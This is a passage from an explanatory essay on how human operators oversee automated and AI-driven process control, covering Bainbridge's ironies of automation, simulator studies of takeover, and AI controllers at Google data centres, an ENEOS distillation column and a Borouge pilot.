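People also want a say when they rely on other people. In another experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues offered some participants a person's forecasts rather than an algorithm's. Allowing small adjustments raised the share who used them from 21% to 41%, about the same increase as for the algorithm. *The dynamics of trust*, which used simulated process control, similarly found that trust affected how people delegated tasks to a human partner, though less strongly than with automation. Apparent resistance to technology may partly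 be resistance to handing a decision to anyone.

### Real control and the feeling of control

In forecasting, letting people make small adjustments worked well. It persuaded them to use a model that usually forecast better than they did, and the limit kept them from changing its forecasts much. They knew their control was limited, because they had to type out a sentence describing the limit before they started, and they still preferred it to having none.

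An industrial operator's control also serves to correct the machine when it is badly wrong. The participants had no information that the model lacked, but Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that larger adjustments may help when people have such information, as an operator might after walking past a leaking pipe.

Suppose the thermometer in the milk plant develops a fault and reads 12 degrees too high. The controller holds the reading at 76 °C, so the milk is really at 64 °C, below the 70 °C required for safety. An operator notices but may change the set point by only 2 degrees, which brings the milk to 66 °C. With an allowance of 10 degrees, the operator could bring it to 74 °C. Allowing 10 degrees rather than 2 hardly affected people's willingness to use the forecasting model, but here it determines whether the operator can make the milk safe.

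A control is real if an operator who knows when and how to use it could act in time to change the outcome of the failures that matter. It can be small and rarely used. A button that only stops the plant, for example, can prevent unsafe milk from leaving the building.

Companies therefore shouldn't treat operators' satisfaction as evidence that the operators have enough control. A manager might well end complaints by offering a 2-degree adjustment, but this could make the plant less safe. The forecasters who could adjust the model became more confident in it, and in John Lee's fourth experiment people monitored automation more often when they distrusted it. If operators respond in the same way, a token control would raise their trust without making the automation more reliable, and they would check it less. No experiment described here tested this, but it would be easy to test on a simulated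 plant by giving one group a useless adjustment and seeing whether they notice a fault later than a group with no adjustment.

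## Bainbridge's argument and the control-room simulators that test it

The students who ran the simulated pasteurisation plant had never spent years controlling a real one, so they had no long-practised skill to lose. Many operators have such skill, and *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gives the classic argument that they are right to worry about losing it. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, used earlier findings about skill, memory and attention, rather than a new experiment, to explain why automating a process can make the operator's remaining work harder. Other researchers have since tested parts of her argument in laboratories and simulated nuclear control rooms.

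### What the designer leaves behind

Bainbridge begins with a designer who considers operators unreliable and tries to remove them from the system. The designer's own mistakes can then become a major source of trouble. The designer also leaves operators with the tasks nobody could work out how to automate. These tasks may have little in common, and operators may get little support for them.

Operators still have to check that the automation is working and take over when it isn't. To take over, they need the manual skill to steady the process and the knowledge to diagnose the fault. Bainbridge cites studies in which experienced operators moved a process to a new level smoothly, with very few adjustments. Beginners overcorrected, and the process swung above and below its target.

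Bainbridge next argues that manual skill fades without use, especially the sense of how much to adjust and when. An experienced operator who spends years monitoring may therefore become inexperienced. Suppose such an operator takes over a tank that should be at 80 °C but has cooled to 74. The operator opens the steam valve too far and the tank reaches 85, then closes it too far and the tank drops to 77. The operator now can't easily tell whether the heater is faulty or the corrections were clumsy, and has more work to do while finding out.

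This step is plausible but weaker than the one before. The studies compared experienced operators with beginners, and Bainbridge cites none that followed experienced operators as they lost practice.

Operators also find it harder to recall knowledge of the process that they rarely use. Bainbridge argues that they develop a working understanding of a plant only by acting on it and seeing the results. Classroom teaching without practical exercises doesn't replace this.

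Even an operator who has kept both skill and knowledge needs to know what the process is doing now. Bainbridge reports that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking control to get a feel for the process. An operator called in by an alarm has no time to do this. Alarms also tend to come when something unusual has gone wrong, so the operator needs more skill and a lighter workload than normal, but is likely to have less skill and a heavier workload.

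### Watching a machine that rarely fails

Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. An automatic alarm therefore has to do the monitoring, which raises the problem of who will notice if the alarm fails.

Some plants make operators write down readings to keep them attentive, but Bainbridge warns that people can write numbers without noticing what they are. Her warning gives some support to the chemical-plant engineer who thought the panel operator's handwritten list of checks was a ritual.

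A controller can also hide a fault by compensating for it. Suppose scale builds up on a tank's heating coil. Over several weeks, the controller gradually opens the steam valve from 40% to 100% to keep the temperature at 80 °C. Once the valve is fully open, the controller can't add more steam, and the tank starts to cool. An operator watching only the temperature sees a sudden failure, whereas someone working the valve by hand would have noticed that the tank needed more and more steam.

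Bainbridge recommends that automatic systems also monitor for such unusual movements and fail obviously. An alarm set to sound when the valve passed 70% would have warned the operator well before the tank cooled.

Checking a computer's decisions is harder than checking a temperature. A computer may consider more factors than a person can, and do it faster, so the operator can judge only whether the result seems acceptable. If the company installed the computer because human judgment wasn't good enough, that judgment is a poor test of its decisions. The Nordic balancing program, for example, often makes choices that operators would not.

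Bainbridge answers that when people must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should work by methods and at a speed they can follow, even if this is less efficient. That can be expensive, as the grid companies' example showed.

### Living on old skills

When Bainbridge was writing, former manual operators were monitoring many of the new automatic systems. She reports a concern that these systems were "riding on their skills", which later generations could not be expected to have. The success of experienced staff could hide the problem until they retired, as it could at a newly computerised paper mill.

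Suppose 20 operators have run a plant by hand before it is automated, and two of them retire each year. Half are left after five years and none after ten. No single year brings a noticeable change, and the automation may be as reliable as on the first day, but after ten years nobody on the staff has ever controlled the plant manually. Refresher training for the original operators would not prevent this, because it would happen even if none of them lost any skill.

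Bainbridge also knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual. She uses this example to introduce how much skill matters to the people who have it, partly because it gives them confidence that they could take over if they had to. Without that skill, she writes, the job is very boring but very responsible. The operators might have been keeping in practice, relieving boredom or avoiding a controller they distrusted, but the anecdote doesn't show which.

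In a preliminary study that Bainbridge cites, operators reported less stress and better health when a process was easy to control, whether they controlled it manually or through adequate automation. These were only correlations, but they are consistent with the views of the grid operators who wanted better automation rather than less of it.

### Her remedies

Bainbridge's remedies depend on how fast the process can go wrong and how much it costs to stop. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the plant should shut down automatically. If a failure develops within seconds, a person cannot help, so the automatic response has to be reliable. If a reliable response is impossible and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, she says, the plant should not be built.

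Some slower failures leave time for a person to act. Operators can learn a few responses so thoroughly that they can carry them out at once, which gives them time to work out what has happened. This requires frequent practice on a realistic simulator, but a much simpler one is enough to teach the basic behaviour of the process.

To maintain manual skills, Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift or, if that idea is "laughable", giving them simulator practice. Twenty minutes in each of 15 shifts would total five hours a month, well below the 14 that British air traffic controllers need to stay qualified. The jobs are too different for the controllers' minimum to serve as a target, but the comparison suggests that 20 minutes a shift is not excessive.

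Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has anticipated, so Bainbridge wants training for extreme situations to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. Written procedures can't cover these faults either. She finds it ironic that companies train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to use their intelligence when the instructions don't apply.

Bainbridge's final irony is that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice in normal work. A company that justified automation by the labour it would save has an incentive to spend less on training. An operator who fears losing skill is then partly predicting that the company will underfund training, and the company could prove that prediction wrong by spending the money.

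In *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* (2017), Strauch, who had retired from the US National Transportation Safety Board, judged that the problems Bainbridge described remained. He counted about 1,800 scholarly works citing her by November 2016. As evidence, he cites accidents, many of them in aviation. They show that the failures she described happen, but looking only at accidents leaves out the occasions when automation prevented one, so this evidence cannot show whether automation made operations more dangerous overall.

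Strauch also describes an experiment by Wickens and Kessel, who found that people detected failures better when they controlled a system manually than when they monitored an automatic one. This result supports one part of the argument, but it is little evidence of what happens as a system becomes more automated.

### The lumberjack effect

In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend a more general version of the idea, called the lumberjack effect. They argue that a higher degree of automation (DOA) improves performance and reduces workload while the automation works as intended, but makes people perform worse when it fails. The name comes from the saying that the taller a tree is, the farther it falls.

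The evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch, Wickens and two co-authors of 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. The researchers ranked these from least to most automated, ranked the results from worst to best, and calculated how closely the two rankings matched. A correlation of +1 would mean that results always improved with more automation, and −1 that they always got worse. For workload, a negative correlation means that people reported less of it with more automation.

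| Measure | Studies | Average correlation with the degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Reported workload | 12 | −0.24 |

The evidence is strongest for the routine benefit. The decline after a failure was also statistically significant (p = 0.03), although only five of the nine studies showed one. The result for situation awareness was barely significant, in a test that looked only for a decline. The fall in workload was not statistically significant.

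These correlations show the direction and consistency of the effect, but not its size. They don't show whether people took twice as long to recover from a failure or only slightly longer. They give some support to an operator's fear of handling each failure worse, but a manager could not use them to calculate whether a plant would have fewer mishandled disturbances in total.

The meta-analysis also suggests that the step from automation that analyses information to automation that chooses what to do matters more than the others. In the six experiments that compared the two, the correlation with routine performance rose to +0.68 and the correlation with performance after a failure fell to −0.90. Onnasch and colleagues suggest that choosing actions keeps people aware of the process, so they are better prepared to take over.

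This is close to the tipping point that Bekier found among air traffic controllers. If both findings are right, people resist automation at roughly the point where it starts to make them worse at taking over, so they may have better reasons to resist than it seems.

However, the evidence for the −0.90 is much weaker than it looks. Only two of the six experiments measured performance after a failure, and researchers who wrote the meta-analysis had conducted both. The match with the tipping point is a good reason to run more experiments, but it isn't yet enough to support a rule for designing control rooms.

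Most participants were students, and only three of the 18 experiments used experts. The automation also failed after working reliably for a limited period within an experiment. The meta-analysis therefore tests Bainbridge's point about losing touch with the current state of the process much better than her point about skills that fade over years.

### Where the trade-off did not appear

In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested the lumberjack effect on expert operators who performed realistic tasks in a full-scope nuclear simulator, which reproduces the whole plant rather than a single task. They did not find the predicted trade-off.

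Jamieson and Skraaning had already lost faith in models that predict performance from the level of automation. Their 2018 talk, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling: Four Studies on the Road to Disillusionment*, drew on research at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway, where experiments on automation went back to 1997. In a reply to David Kaber, another automation researcher, they argue that simple and complex systems differ in kind. A complex plant can behave in ways that nobody could predict from its parts, so they prefer to build design principles from observations of complex work.

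That is a serious objection to applying results from student experiments directly to a control room. But it also limits their own result, because if findings don't transfer easily between systems, the absence of a trade-off in one nuclear simulator is weak evidence about a refinery or an electricity grid.

Wickens and colleagues accept that the degree of automation had no effect in the nuclear study, but deny that the study properly tested the trade-off. A proper test needs a more automated version that improves routine operation, because otherwise there is no benefit to weigh against the drawbacks. The automation must also fail in a way that people have to handle themselves, so that researchers can measure the takeover.

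Expert crews may also actually be less vulnerable. They know the plant, can correct each other and, in the nuclear industry, have to train regularly on simulators. This would support Bainbridge's remedy rather than refute her argument, because unusually well-trained crews are unlikely to show the effects of too little training.

Alternatively, the effect may be real but hard to detect. In *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6*, a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission research report, Watkins, Grasso and colleagues point out that real operators can take many paths to a successful outcome, which makes controlled experiments difficult. If one crew handles a failure by changing a pump and another by opening a valve, those differences may hide a modest effect of automation.

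Some nuclear research does find the trade-off. Watkins and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Qing and co-authors in which more automated emergency procedures reduced both workload and situation awareness compared with paper ones. It is still unclear whether the trade-off holds for experienced crews, and neither side has enough evidence to say how much automation is too much for a plant.

### Approving a step or having to stop it

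*Levels of Automation for a Computer-Based Procedure for Simulated Nuclear Power Plant Operation* (Schreck and colleagues, 2025) compared having a human in the loop with having one on the loop during a simulated nuclear emergency. Watkins and colleagues report an experiment with nearly identical figures, so the two publications should count as one study.

The 45 participants were students with no experience of running a nuclear plant. They followed a computerised procedure for a complete loss of alternating-current power, shortened to 25 steps. In 17 steps they checked the state of an instrument or control, in four they watched an instrument for a change, and in four they operated a control. They also had to watch 12 gauges and tap any that fell below 20%, which happened ten times in each run.

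Each student did one run "by consent", in which they had to approve or override the automation at each step. In the other run, "by exception", the automation went ahead unless they objected within a set time. The students knew the automation was highly reliable but not perfect, and it was wrong on two of the checking steps.

| Average result | By consent | By exception |
|---|---|---|
| Response time, checking steps | 6.1 seconds | 4.7 seconds |
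| Response time, operating a control | 8.6 seconds | 6.9 seconds |
| Sense of time pressure (0–100) | 19 | 28 |
| Overall workload (0–100) | 22 | 25 |
| Low gauges noticed | 59% | 65% |

Students responded significantly faster when working by exception, but they also felt significantly more time pressure. Overall workload and the gauges they noticed did not differ significantly. Ratings taken during the runs and some measures of brain and heart activity also suggested that working by exception took more effort.

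The sense of pressure is understandable, because an operator who has to object must understand the step before time runs out, or it goes ahead anyway. When the operator has to approve the step instead, the procedure waits while they think. The controllers who reviewed the CODA assistant had a similar complaint about its five-second veto. The deadline may also explain part of the gain in speed.

Some automation still seems to have made the work easier than none. Schreck and colleagues compared the consent runs with an earlier experiment in which students followed a similar procedure without automation. Overall workload was 31 without automation and 22 with it, and frustration was 34 without and 19 with. But mental demand was almost the same, at 39 and 38. The comparison is rough because the earlier experiment had different participants, used a slightly different panel and grouped the steps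 by type.

The experiment did not measure situation awareness. The published results also leave out how often students caught the two wrong steps, so it is unclear whether they missed more errors when they responded faster. An operator choosing between the two arrangements would care more about missed errors than about a difference of a second or two.

### Catching wrong advice

A second experiment by Watkins and colleagues did measure accuracy. Thirty-one students worked by consent through 45 steps. In 20 of these, they approved or rejected a proposed rate for changing the plant's power. Six of the automation's 45 recommendations were wrong.

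On average, the students got 94% of the checking steps and 97% of the power changes right. Watkins and colleagues conclude that performance stayed high despite the occasional failures. But two of the 17 checking recommendations were wrong, so a student who approved everything without looking would have scored 88% on the checking steps. The students' 94% is about 16 steps out of 17. They could have reached it by accepting all the good advice and catching half of the bad, or by catching all the bad advice and rejecting some of the good.

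An overall score is therefore a poor measure of oversight when the automation is usually right. If the automation made one mistake in 1,000 steps, an operator who never checked anything would score 99.9%. To test whether operators can catch errors, a plant has to count the errors they catch.

Watkins and colleagues also report how much the students depended on the automation. For checking steps and power changes, their formula counts correctly rejected advice as dependence, so it gives exactly the same numbers as accuracy. The 94% dependence reported for checking steps is therefore not evidence that the students were complacent.

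The students did worst when they had to keep watching. Each detection step involved monitoring one instrument for five minutes. They got 83% of these steps right and noticed only 58% of the low gauges. Yet they rated their overall workload at about 17 out of 100. An earlier experiment in the same programme found that detection declined even within a five-minute task, so Bainbridge's half-hour limit may be too long for some displays.

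This matters for plants that expect to have one operator supervise several units because automation has made each of them easy. The students reported plenty of spare capacity but still missed four in ten of the low gauges. They may have paid less attention to the gauges because these were a secondary task, and a working operator would have stronger reasons to care. But a low workload rating does not guarantee that someone will notice a problem.

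### Displays and procedures that help people step in

Showing operators what the automation is doing sometimes helps. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, found benefits when displays showed what automation that controlled individual components was doing. The benefits did not reappear in a third experiment, in which the automation carried out procedures.

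The difference may lie in how much operators have to follow. An operator can see at a glance that a controller is opening a valve. To judge a program that works through a procedure, the operator may also need to know why it is taking this step, what it will do next and which conditions it has already checked. A display that lists the program's actions shows only part of this information.

More information can also distract people from the plant. Watkins and colleagues describe a 2010 study by Skraaning, Eitrheim and Lau, in which a more transparent display improved operators' situation awareness and trust in the automation. The display did not improve performance overall, and it made operators worse at detecting disturbances, possibly because they were trying to watch the automation and the process at once.

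Computerised procedures are another way to support people. Basic ones show the instructions on a screen much as they would appear on paper, while more advanced ones add live readings or controls. Hall and colleagues (2023), in *A Comparison of Three Types of Computer-Based Procedures*, divided 27 people among three versions and had them start up a simplified simulated plant and deal with a loss of feedwater. The results only partly matched the researchers' predictions, but the version with readings and no controls had some performance benefits. People using this version don't have to search for the readings, but they still operate the equipment separately.

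Even a simple pointer to an instrument may encourage people to act for themselves. In the second experiment by Watkins and colleagues, the automation highlighted either the exact instrument or a larger area containing it. In the detection steps, students relied on the automation's evaluation 41% of the time when it marked the exact instrument and 52% when it marked only the area. Their overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two conditions.

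These designs have more support than giving the machine more of the decisions, but the evidence comes from small studies. The best current choice for a plant that relies on human takeover is probably to put the relevant readings next to each step, show what individual controllers are doing, and leave the choice of action to the operator. The plant should then test the design with failures, since a display that people like in normal operation may not help them in an emergency.

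Bainbridge notes that people remember information better when they have had to think about its meaning. If a display makes the state of the plant so clear that operators hardly have to think, they may respond faster but learn less about how the process works. She presents this as speculation, and the simulator studies don't settle it. Trainers could reduce the risk by hiding the display's extra help during some exercises and checking whether operators can still explain what is happening.

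Operators may reject automation even when it is faster. Watkins and colleagues cite a 2006 study by Huang and co-authors in which automatic alarm resets took less time and effort than manual ones, but experienced operators still preferred to reset alarms themselves. Resetting an alarm by hand can be the moment when an operator registers that something has happened. Before automating resets, a plant could test whether operators remember fewer alarms when they don't reset them by hand.

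### Why a short trial cannot measure years of disuse

The losses Bainbridge describes take very different lengths of time to develop, and a student experiment can capture only the quickest. The times in the last two rows of this table are estimates.

| What people may lose | When the loss could appear | What one session with students can show |
|---|---|---|
| Attention to a quiet instrument | Within minutes | How quickly they start to miss changes |
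| Knowledge of what the process is doing now | Within a shift | How badly a sudden takeover goes |
| A practised feel for manual control | Months or years | Nothing, because students never had it |
| Experience among the staff as a whole | As veterans retire | Nothing |

A longer session would not solve the problem. If students controlled a simulated plant by hand for a day and then monitored its automation for a month, their skill might fade quickly because they had barely learned it. An operator with 20 years' experience might keep the skill much longer, so the experiment could exaggerate the loss. It could also understate the loss, because an operator might monitor a reliable plant for ten years rather than a month.

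To measure the loss, researchers would have to follow working operators for years. They could give some crews regular periods of manual control and others none, and test both every year on the same kinds of unannounced failure in a simulator. They would need to score operators who had once run the plant by hand separately from those who never had. Otherwise, a decline caused by experienced operators retiring could be mistaken for forgetting.

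Students are also poor substitutes for experienced operators in studies of trust. Watkins and colleagues found that their students trusted the automation only moderately, although it was right about nine times in ten. They suggest that greater familiarity might increase trust and make people check less. A single session with an unfamiliar machine could therefore miss the complacency that develops after years without a serious failure.

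For some future plants, though, inexperience is realistic. Watkins and colleagues point out that operators of a plant with a new design will generally lack experience with it. The first crew of a highly automated reactor may understand nuclear power well but never have run that type of reactor by hand. If the automation failed, they would depend on whatever practice the company had provided, whereas the supervisors of Bainbridge's day could draw on their own manual experience.

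## Plants and data centres where AI sets the controls

For more than four years, an AI controller at a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, has adjusted two valves that operators used to adjust about every 15 minutes. Google has let AI run the cooling in some of its data centres since 2018. In Abu Dhabi, the petrochemical company Borouge is testing an AI that corrects abnormal situations. Working operators oversee these systems on real equipment, but almost all the public information about the systems comes from the companies that own or sell them.

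### Automatic set points before AI

Plants automated set-point changes long before they had AI. Most control loops use a PID controller, which bases its correction on how large the gap is between the reading and the set point, how long it has lasted and how fast it is changing. Advanced process control (APC) sits above these loops. It uses a model, built by engineers, of how the process responds to changes. APC predicts what will happen next and moves several set points at once, usually to make as much product as possible without crossing a limit.

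Chemical Processing's *AI Comes to Advanced Process Control*, a 2026 trade-magazine report, gives an example from Dave Strobhar, a human factors engineer. When the belt on a cooling fan broke, one operator knew that the advanced process control (APC) system would react to the rising temperature by cutting the feed. The operator adjusted the model by hand to keep the feed steady during the repair, and the unit was back to normal within 20 minutes. Another operator on the same type of unit could explain a cut in the feed only by saying that the APC had done it.

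Strobhar says operators became rusty as APC took over, and recalls one telling him that it "makes good operators better and bad operators worse". These are a consultant's recollections rather than measurements, but they suggest that some of the effects people now fear from AI began with ordinary automation.

The AI controllers in this section learn more of their behaviour themselves. In reinforcement learning, a program tries different actions, receives a score for results such as energy saved, and gradually favours the actions that score well.

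| | Conventional APC | Learning controller |
|---|---|---|
| What engineers specify | A model of the process, a goal and limits | A score to maximise and limits |
| How it chooses an action | It calculates the action from the model | It applies what it learned from data or a simulator |
| Whether an engineer can trace the reason | Usually | Often with difficulty |
| When its behaviour changes | When engineers update the model | Sometimes daily, as it learns from new data |

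The boundary between AI and APC is not sharp. *Data Center Cooling using Model-predictive Control* (Lu, Ryu and colleagues, 2018) describes another Google system, which regulates air on the server floor, as reinforcement learning, although model-predictive control is a standard APC method. Jonathan Alexander, who manages AI at the chemical company Albemarle, told Chemical Processing that vendors relabel existing products as AI to attract investment. Both kinds of controller move set points without waiting for an operator's approval. The main difference for the operator is that the learning kind is harder to predict.

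### Google's data-centre cooling

In 2014, Data Center Knowledge's *Google Using Machine Learning to Boost Data Center Efficiency* reassured readers that machine learning would not take over the management of any Google data centre. By 2016, Google was using an AI to recommend cooling settings and reported a 40% cut in the energy used for cooling. Operators were still in the loop because they decided whether to follow the recommendations. In 2018, Google let the AI apply its settings directly, which moved operators "on the loop", where they supervised the system instead of approving each change.

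*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) credits the operators with the idea of letting AI set the controls. The AI's recommendations had taught them useful practices, such as spreading the load over more equipment, but carrying them out took too much effort and supervision. The operators asked whether they could have similar savings without the manual work. This is the company's account, but it resembles the Nordic respondent's view that people could not keep repeating the same steps every 15 minutes. Both suggest that operators may not want the work of staying in the loop.

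Google's system reads thousands of sensors every five minutes. Neural networks, programs that learn patterns from data, predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use and temperature. The system picks the combination that should use the least energy within its safety limits. A local controller checks the choice against its own limits before applying it.

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar algorithm in more detail. DeepMind, Google and the equipment company Trane tested it at a university and at a building with shops, flats and a clinic. The algorithm read 50 measurements and controlled 12 settings, including target temperatures and which machines were running.

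Fifty-nine limits applied to the settings themselves, and the program could guarantee these by never choosing a forbidden setting. Another 24 applied to measurements that would result from its choices, which it could only predict. It made each prediction with several neural networks and treated disagreement among them as uncertainty. For an upper limit, it kept a setting only if:

predicted value + α × uncertainty ≤ limit

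The number α determines how cautious the program is. Suppose the water must stay at or below 7.5 °C and α is 2. If the program predicts a peak of 7.0 °C with an uncertainty of 0.3 °C, it adds twice the uncertainty to the prediction, gets 7.6 °C and rejects the setting. It accepts a setting with a predicted peak of 7.2 °C and an uncertainty of 0.1 °C, despite the warmer prediction, because the total is 7.4 °C.

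The building managers could judge whether a situation was acceptable, but they struggled to list in advance every rule that should limit the program. Some combinations of rules left the program with no permitted setting. Gamble and Gao cite operator-defined limits as one way Google's staff keep control. If so, the operators went from adjusting equipment to writing their judgment into rules, which Luo and colleagues found difficult and prone to error.

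Operators at Google's data centres can turn off AI control at any time, and the conventional on-site rules then run the cooling. Because operators don't have to take over by hand, they can act on a doubt about the AI much more easily. The system also switches itself to a neutral state if it breaks a safety limit.

The reported saving rose from 12% to around 30% over the first nine months of direct control. Google had given the AI narrower limits for safety, which may be why it saved less than the 40% reported in 2016. The 30% comes from comparing the system with the cooling plants' past performance, so other changes could have contributed. Luo and colleagues instead alternated daily between the AI and a conventional controller that engineers had recently tuned, and compared hours with similar weather and demand. They found savings of 9% and 13%. These figures are more reliable than Google's,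 but they don't refute them because the sites were different.

In *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018), the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey estimates that cooling accounts for around 10% of a data centre's energy use, so a 30% saving on cooling is about 3% of the total.

The evidence about operators' opinions is thin. In the 2018 announcement, one operator, Dan Fuenffinger, called it "amazing" to see the AI learn to use winter weather to produce colder water, but Google chose that quotation for its own publicity. Joe Kava, then Google's vice president for data centres, told a reporter that managers trusted the earlier system and had few concerns about giving AI more control. There is no sign that anyone surveyed the operators themselves.

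The system's current state is also unclear. In *The One With Data Centers and Peter Pellerzi*, a Google podcast recorded in early 2025, an engineer at Google says the company has used machine learning to run cooling plants for several years. Google's *Driving sustainable innovation for society*, a web page with efficiency figures for 2025, does not mention AI-controlled cooling. The AI is probably still running, but neither source reports how many sites use it, what its current limits are or how often operators turn it off.

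*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count the data-centre system as confirmed reinforcement learning without a public primary source. But Luo and colleagues, many of them from Google and DeepMind, call their similar algorithm reinforcement learning, which is fairly good evidence that the data-centre system uses it too.

### A distillation column in Yokkaichi

The ENEOS Materials column at Yokkaichi purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. Operators had to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. They adjusted two valves every 15 minutes, or about 32 times in an eight-hour shift. According to Yokogawa (2023), the company that supplied the AI, neither PID control nor APC could handle the task, so it depended on the judgment of experienced staff. The AI therefore replaced people's decisions rather than an older automatic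 controller.

In Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, ENEOS manager Yoshiro Sakura describes how the company introduced the AI controller. Engineers built a simulator from plant data and trained the controller on it. They then reviewed its actions and trained it further if its behaviour was hard to explain or the energy benefit was unclear. For six months, operators examined its recommendations and typed in the ones they accepted. The AI controlled the valves directly only after that.

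In early 2022, the controller ran for 35 days without a manual takeover or any product outside its specification. It kept working as outdoor temperatures varied by about 40 °C over the year, and ENEOS formally adopted it in March 2023. At a conference in 2026, Sakura said the controller had run for more than four years with no problems related to the model.

The AI controller has to stay within limits set by rules. The plant's alarms work separately from it, and so do the interlocks that block dangerous actions or shut equipment down. Operators can stop the AI and return to the conventional control system.

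Returning to that system may be hard because it needed frequent help from people to do this job. Unless ENEOS has since found another method, an operator who turns off the AI must go back to adjusting two valves every 15 minutes. A director at ENEOS said in 2023 that experienced staff were retiring across the industry. Each year that the AI runs reliably could leave fewer people at the plant who have ever done the task, and neither company mentions operators continuing to practise it. Operators at Yokkaichi may have to rely on their own skill, whereas Google's have an automatic fallback.

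The companies report that the AI uses about 40% less steam to maintain the liquid level than manual control did. This figure does not include steam used elsewhere in the plant, and both the owner and the vendor have an interest in a high number. The saving may well be real, since a controller can make small corrections at any hour, but the companies have not published enough data for outsiders to check it.

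Yokogawa also says the AI reduced operators' workload and mental stress. The reduced workload is plausible because the AI took over a repetitive task. The claim about stress needs evidence from the operators, and the announcement includes none. Operators might be relieved to stop adjusting valves, or they might worry about having to start again after years without practice. Sakura, a manager, said the six-month review helped operators understand and trust the model, but he was speaking at Yokogawa's customer conference, and Yokogawa sponsored the coverage. Neither the announcement nor the conference coverage quotes an operator.

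### The Borouge pilot

The systems at Google and Yokkaichi mostly make routine adjustments. Borouge's system is more ambitious because it handles abnormal situations at the company's Ruwais complex. *Industrial AI Is Ready for More Authority* (Ford, 2026), written for the system's maker, Honeywell, says the AI identified and corrected these situations in closed-loop operation with minimal operator oversight. *Honeywell pushes industrial automation toward “autonomous control rooms” with Borouge Pilot* (Indian Chemical News, 2026) describes the product more cautiously, saying it recommends corrective actions and in some cases carries them out.

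The Borouge project is still a pilot. Honeywell's June 2026 announcement calls it a proof of concept, although it also quotes a Honeywell executive saying that the product "brings autonomous control rooms into production" (Honeywell, 2026). Borouge planned to demonstrate the product further and consider using it more widely, while Honeywell planned to start selling it in the third quarter. Ford was still calling the project a pilot in late August.

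Process Worldwide's *Borouge Completes Proof of Concept for AI-Powered Autonomous Operations* reports potential rather than achieved gains from the trial: up to 20% higher efficiency, 20% less downtime and up to 15% lower operating costs. Honeywell adds that the platform predicted alarms an average of 5 to 10 minutes ahead across several pilots, but does not report how many alarms the platform missed or how often it predicted one that never occurred.

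These accounts leave out most of what an operator would need to know, including what the AI measures, which settings it can change, what limits it has, who can turn it off and what then takes over. Ford argues that organisations need explicit rules on these matters but does not give Borouge's. His full title adds that operators will decide how much authority AI gets, but he does not report what any operator at Ruwais thinks.

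Those views would matter more here than at Google, because an AI that corrects abnormal situations takes over some of the difficult decisions that, according to Pöhler and colleagues, operators often want to keep. The operator is then left with the problems the AI could not solve, and the AI's failed attempts may already have changed the state of the plant.

Honeywell expects the product to widen operators' responsibilities and help less experienced operators run a plant with knowledge comparable to a veteran's. A newcomer with a good AI may match a veteran on faults the AI recognises, but when the AI does not recognise a fault, the plant depends on a less experienced operator who is looking after more equipment.

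### Turning off what nobody can explain

Brian Ashcraft, an engineering specialist at the chemical company Dow, told Chemical Processing that if you can't explain what you see, "the operator is obligated to turn it off", because the operator's job is to keep the plant safe and running. Ashcraft is not an operator, and he was discussing AI that gives advice. But his argument applies even more strongly to AI that acts, because an operator can ignore advice.

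Google would have saved less energy if it had followed the rule literally. Structured Cabling News' *Google is Switching to a Self-Driving Data Center Management System* (2018) describes how the AI changed the cooling at one data centre during a tornado watch. Operators found the change counterintuitive, but on closer scrutiny it was what was needed to save energy in those conditions. In Trellis' *Why Google is ready to entrust energy management to AI*, Gao says the AI also suggested reducing a flow of water that engineers would conventionally have increased. Pellerzi remembers watching it turn down a chiller and wondering "what is it doing?" After a while, he saw that slightly faster fans and pumps could provide the same cooling with less power.

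Google's staff had time to keep watching because the AI had firm limits and a conventional controller was ready to take over. An operator in charge of hot, flammable liquids may have much less time. A workable version of Ashcraft's rule would therefore limit how long an unexplained action may continue, based on how much damage the controller could do within its limits in that time. The plant could set this time limit for each controller in advance, so that operators don't have to work it out during a shift.

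In the two buildings, Luo and colleagues' program sometimes chose a setting partly because the effect was uncertain and the program could learn from the result. An operator might therefore find no way that the setting helped the building. A controller that experiments on a live process should at least mark its experiments on the screen.

An explanation can also be clear and wrong. Neve, in *Artificial Intelligence in Process Control*, describes a case in which an AI suggested replacing a thermocouple, a type of temperature sensor, when the real fault was a sticky fuel valve. The plant restarted with the valve still faulty, and a furnace caught fire. Neve does not identify the plant, so nobody can check the details. The AI's suggestion was easy to understand, but the staff needed a way to test it, such as a second temperature reading.

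Heiko Claussen of the software company AspenTech warns in Chemical Processing that a language model's explanation of a controller would just be made up. AspenTech's AI adviser instead runs simulations and links each option to the simulation behind it. Dow tested it on a couple of applications with mixed results. Dow's specialists felt they learned little more from it than from their existing displays, and the company has not given it to operators because of the cost. Ashcraft thinks such tools may help newer staff most but worries that these staff will carry out a recommendation without finding out what caused the problem.

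When its controller showed unexplained behaviour, ENEOS sent it back for training before operators had to work with it. This spares operators from judging a strange action under pressure. But engineers may reject a good strategy because they don't understand it yet, and some of the savings from Google's AI came from strategies that Google's engineers had not considered.

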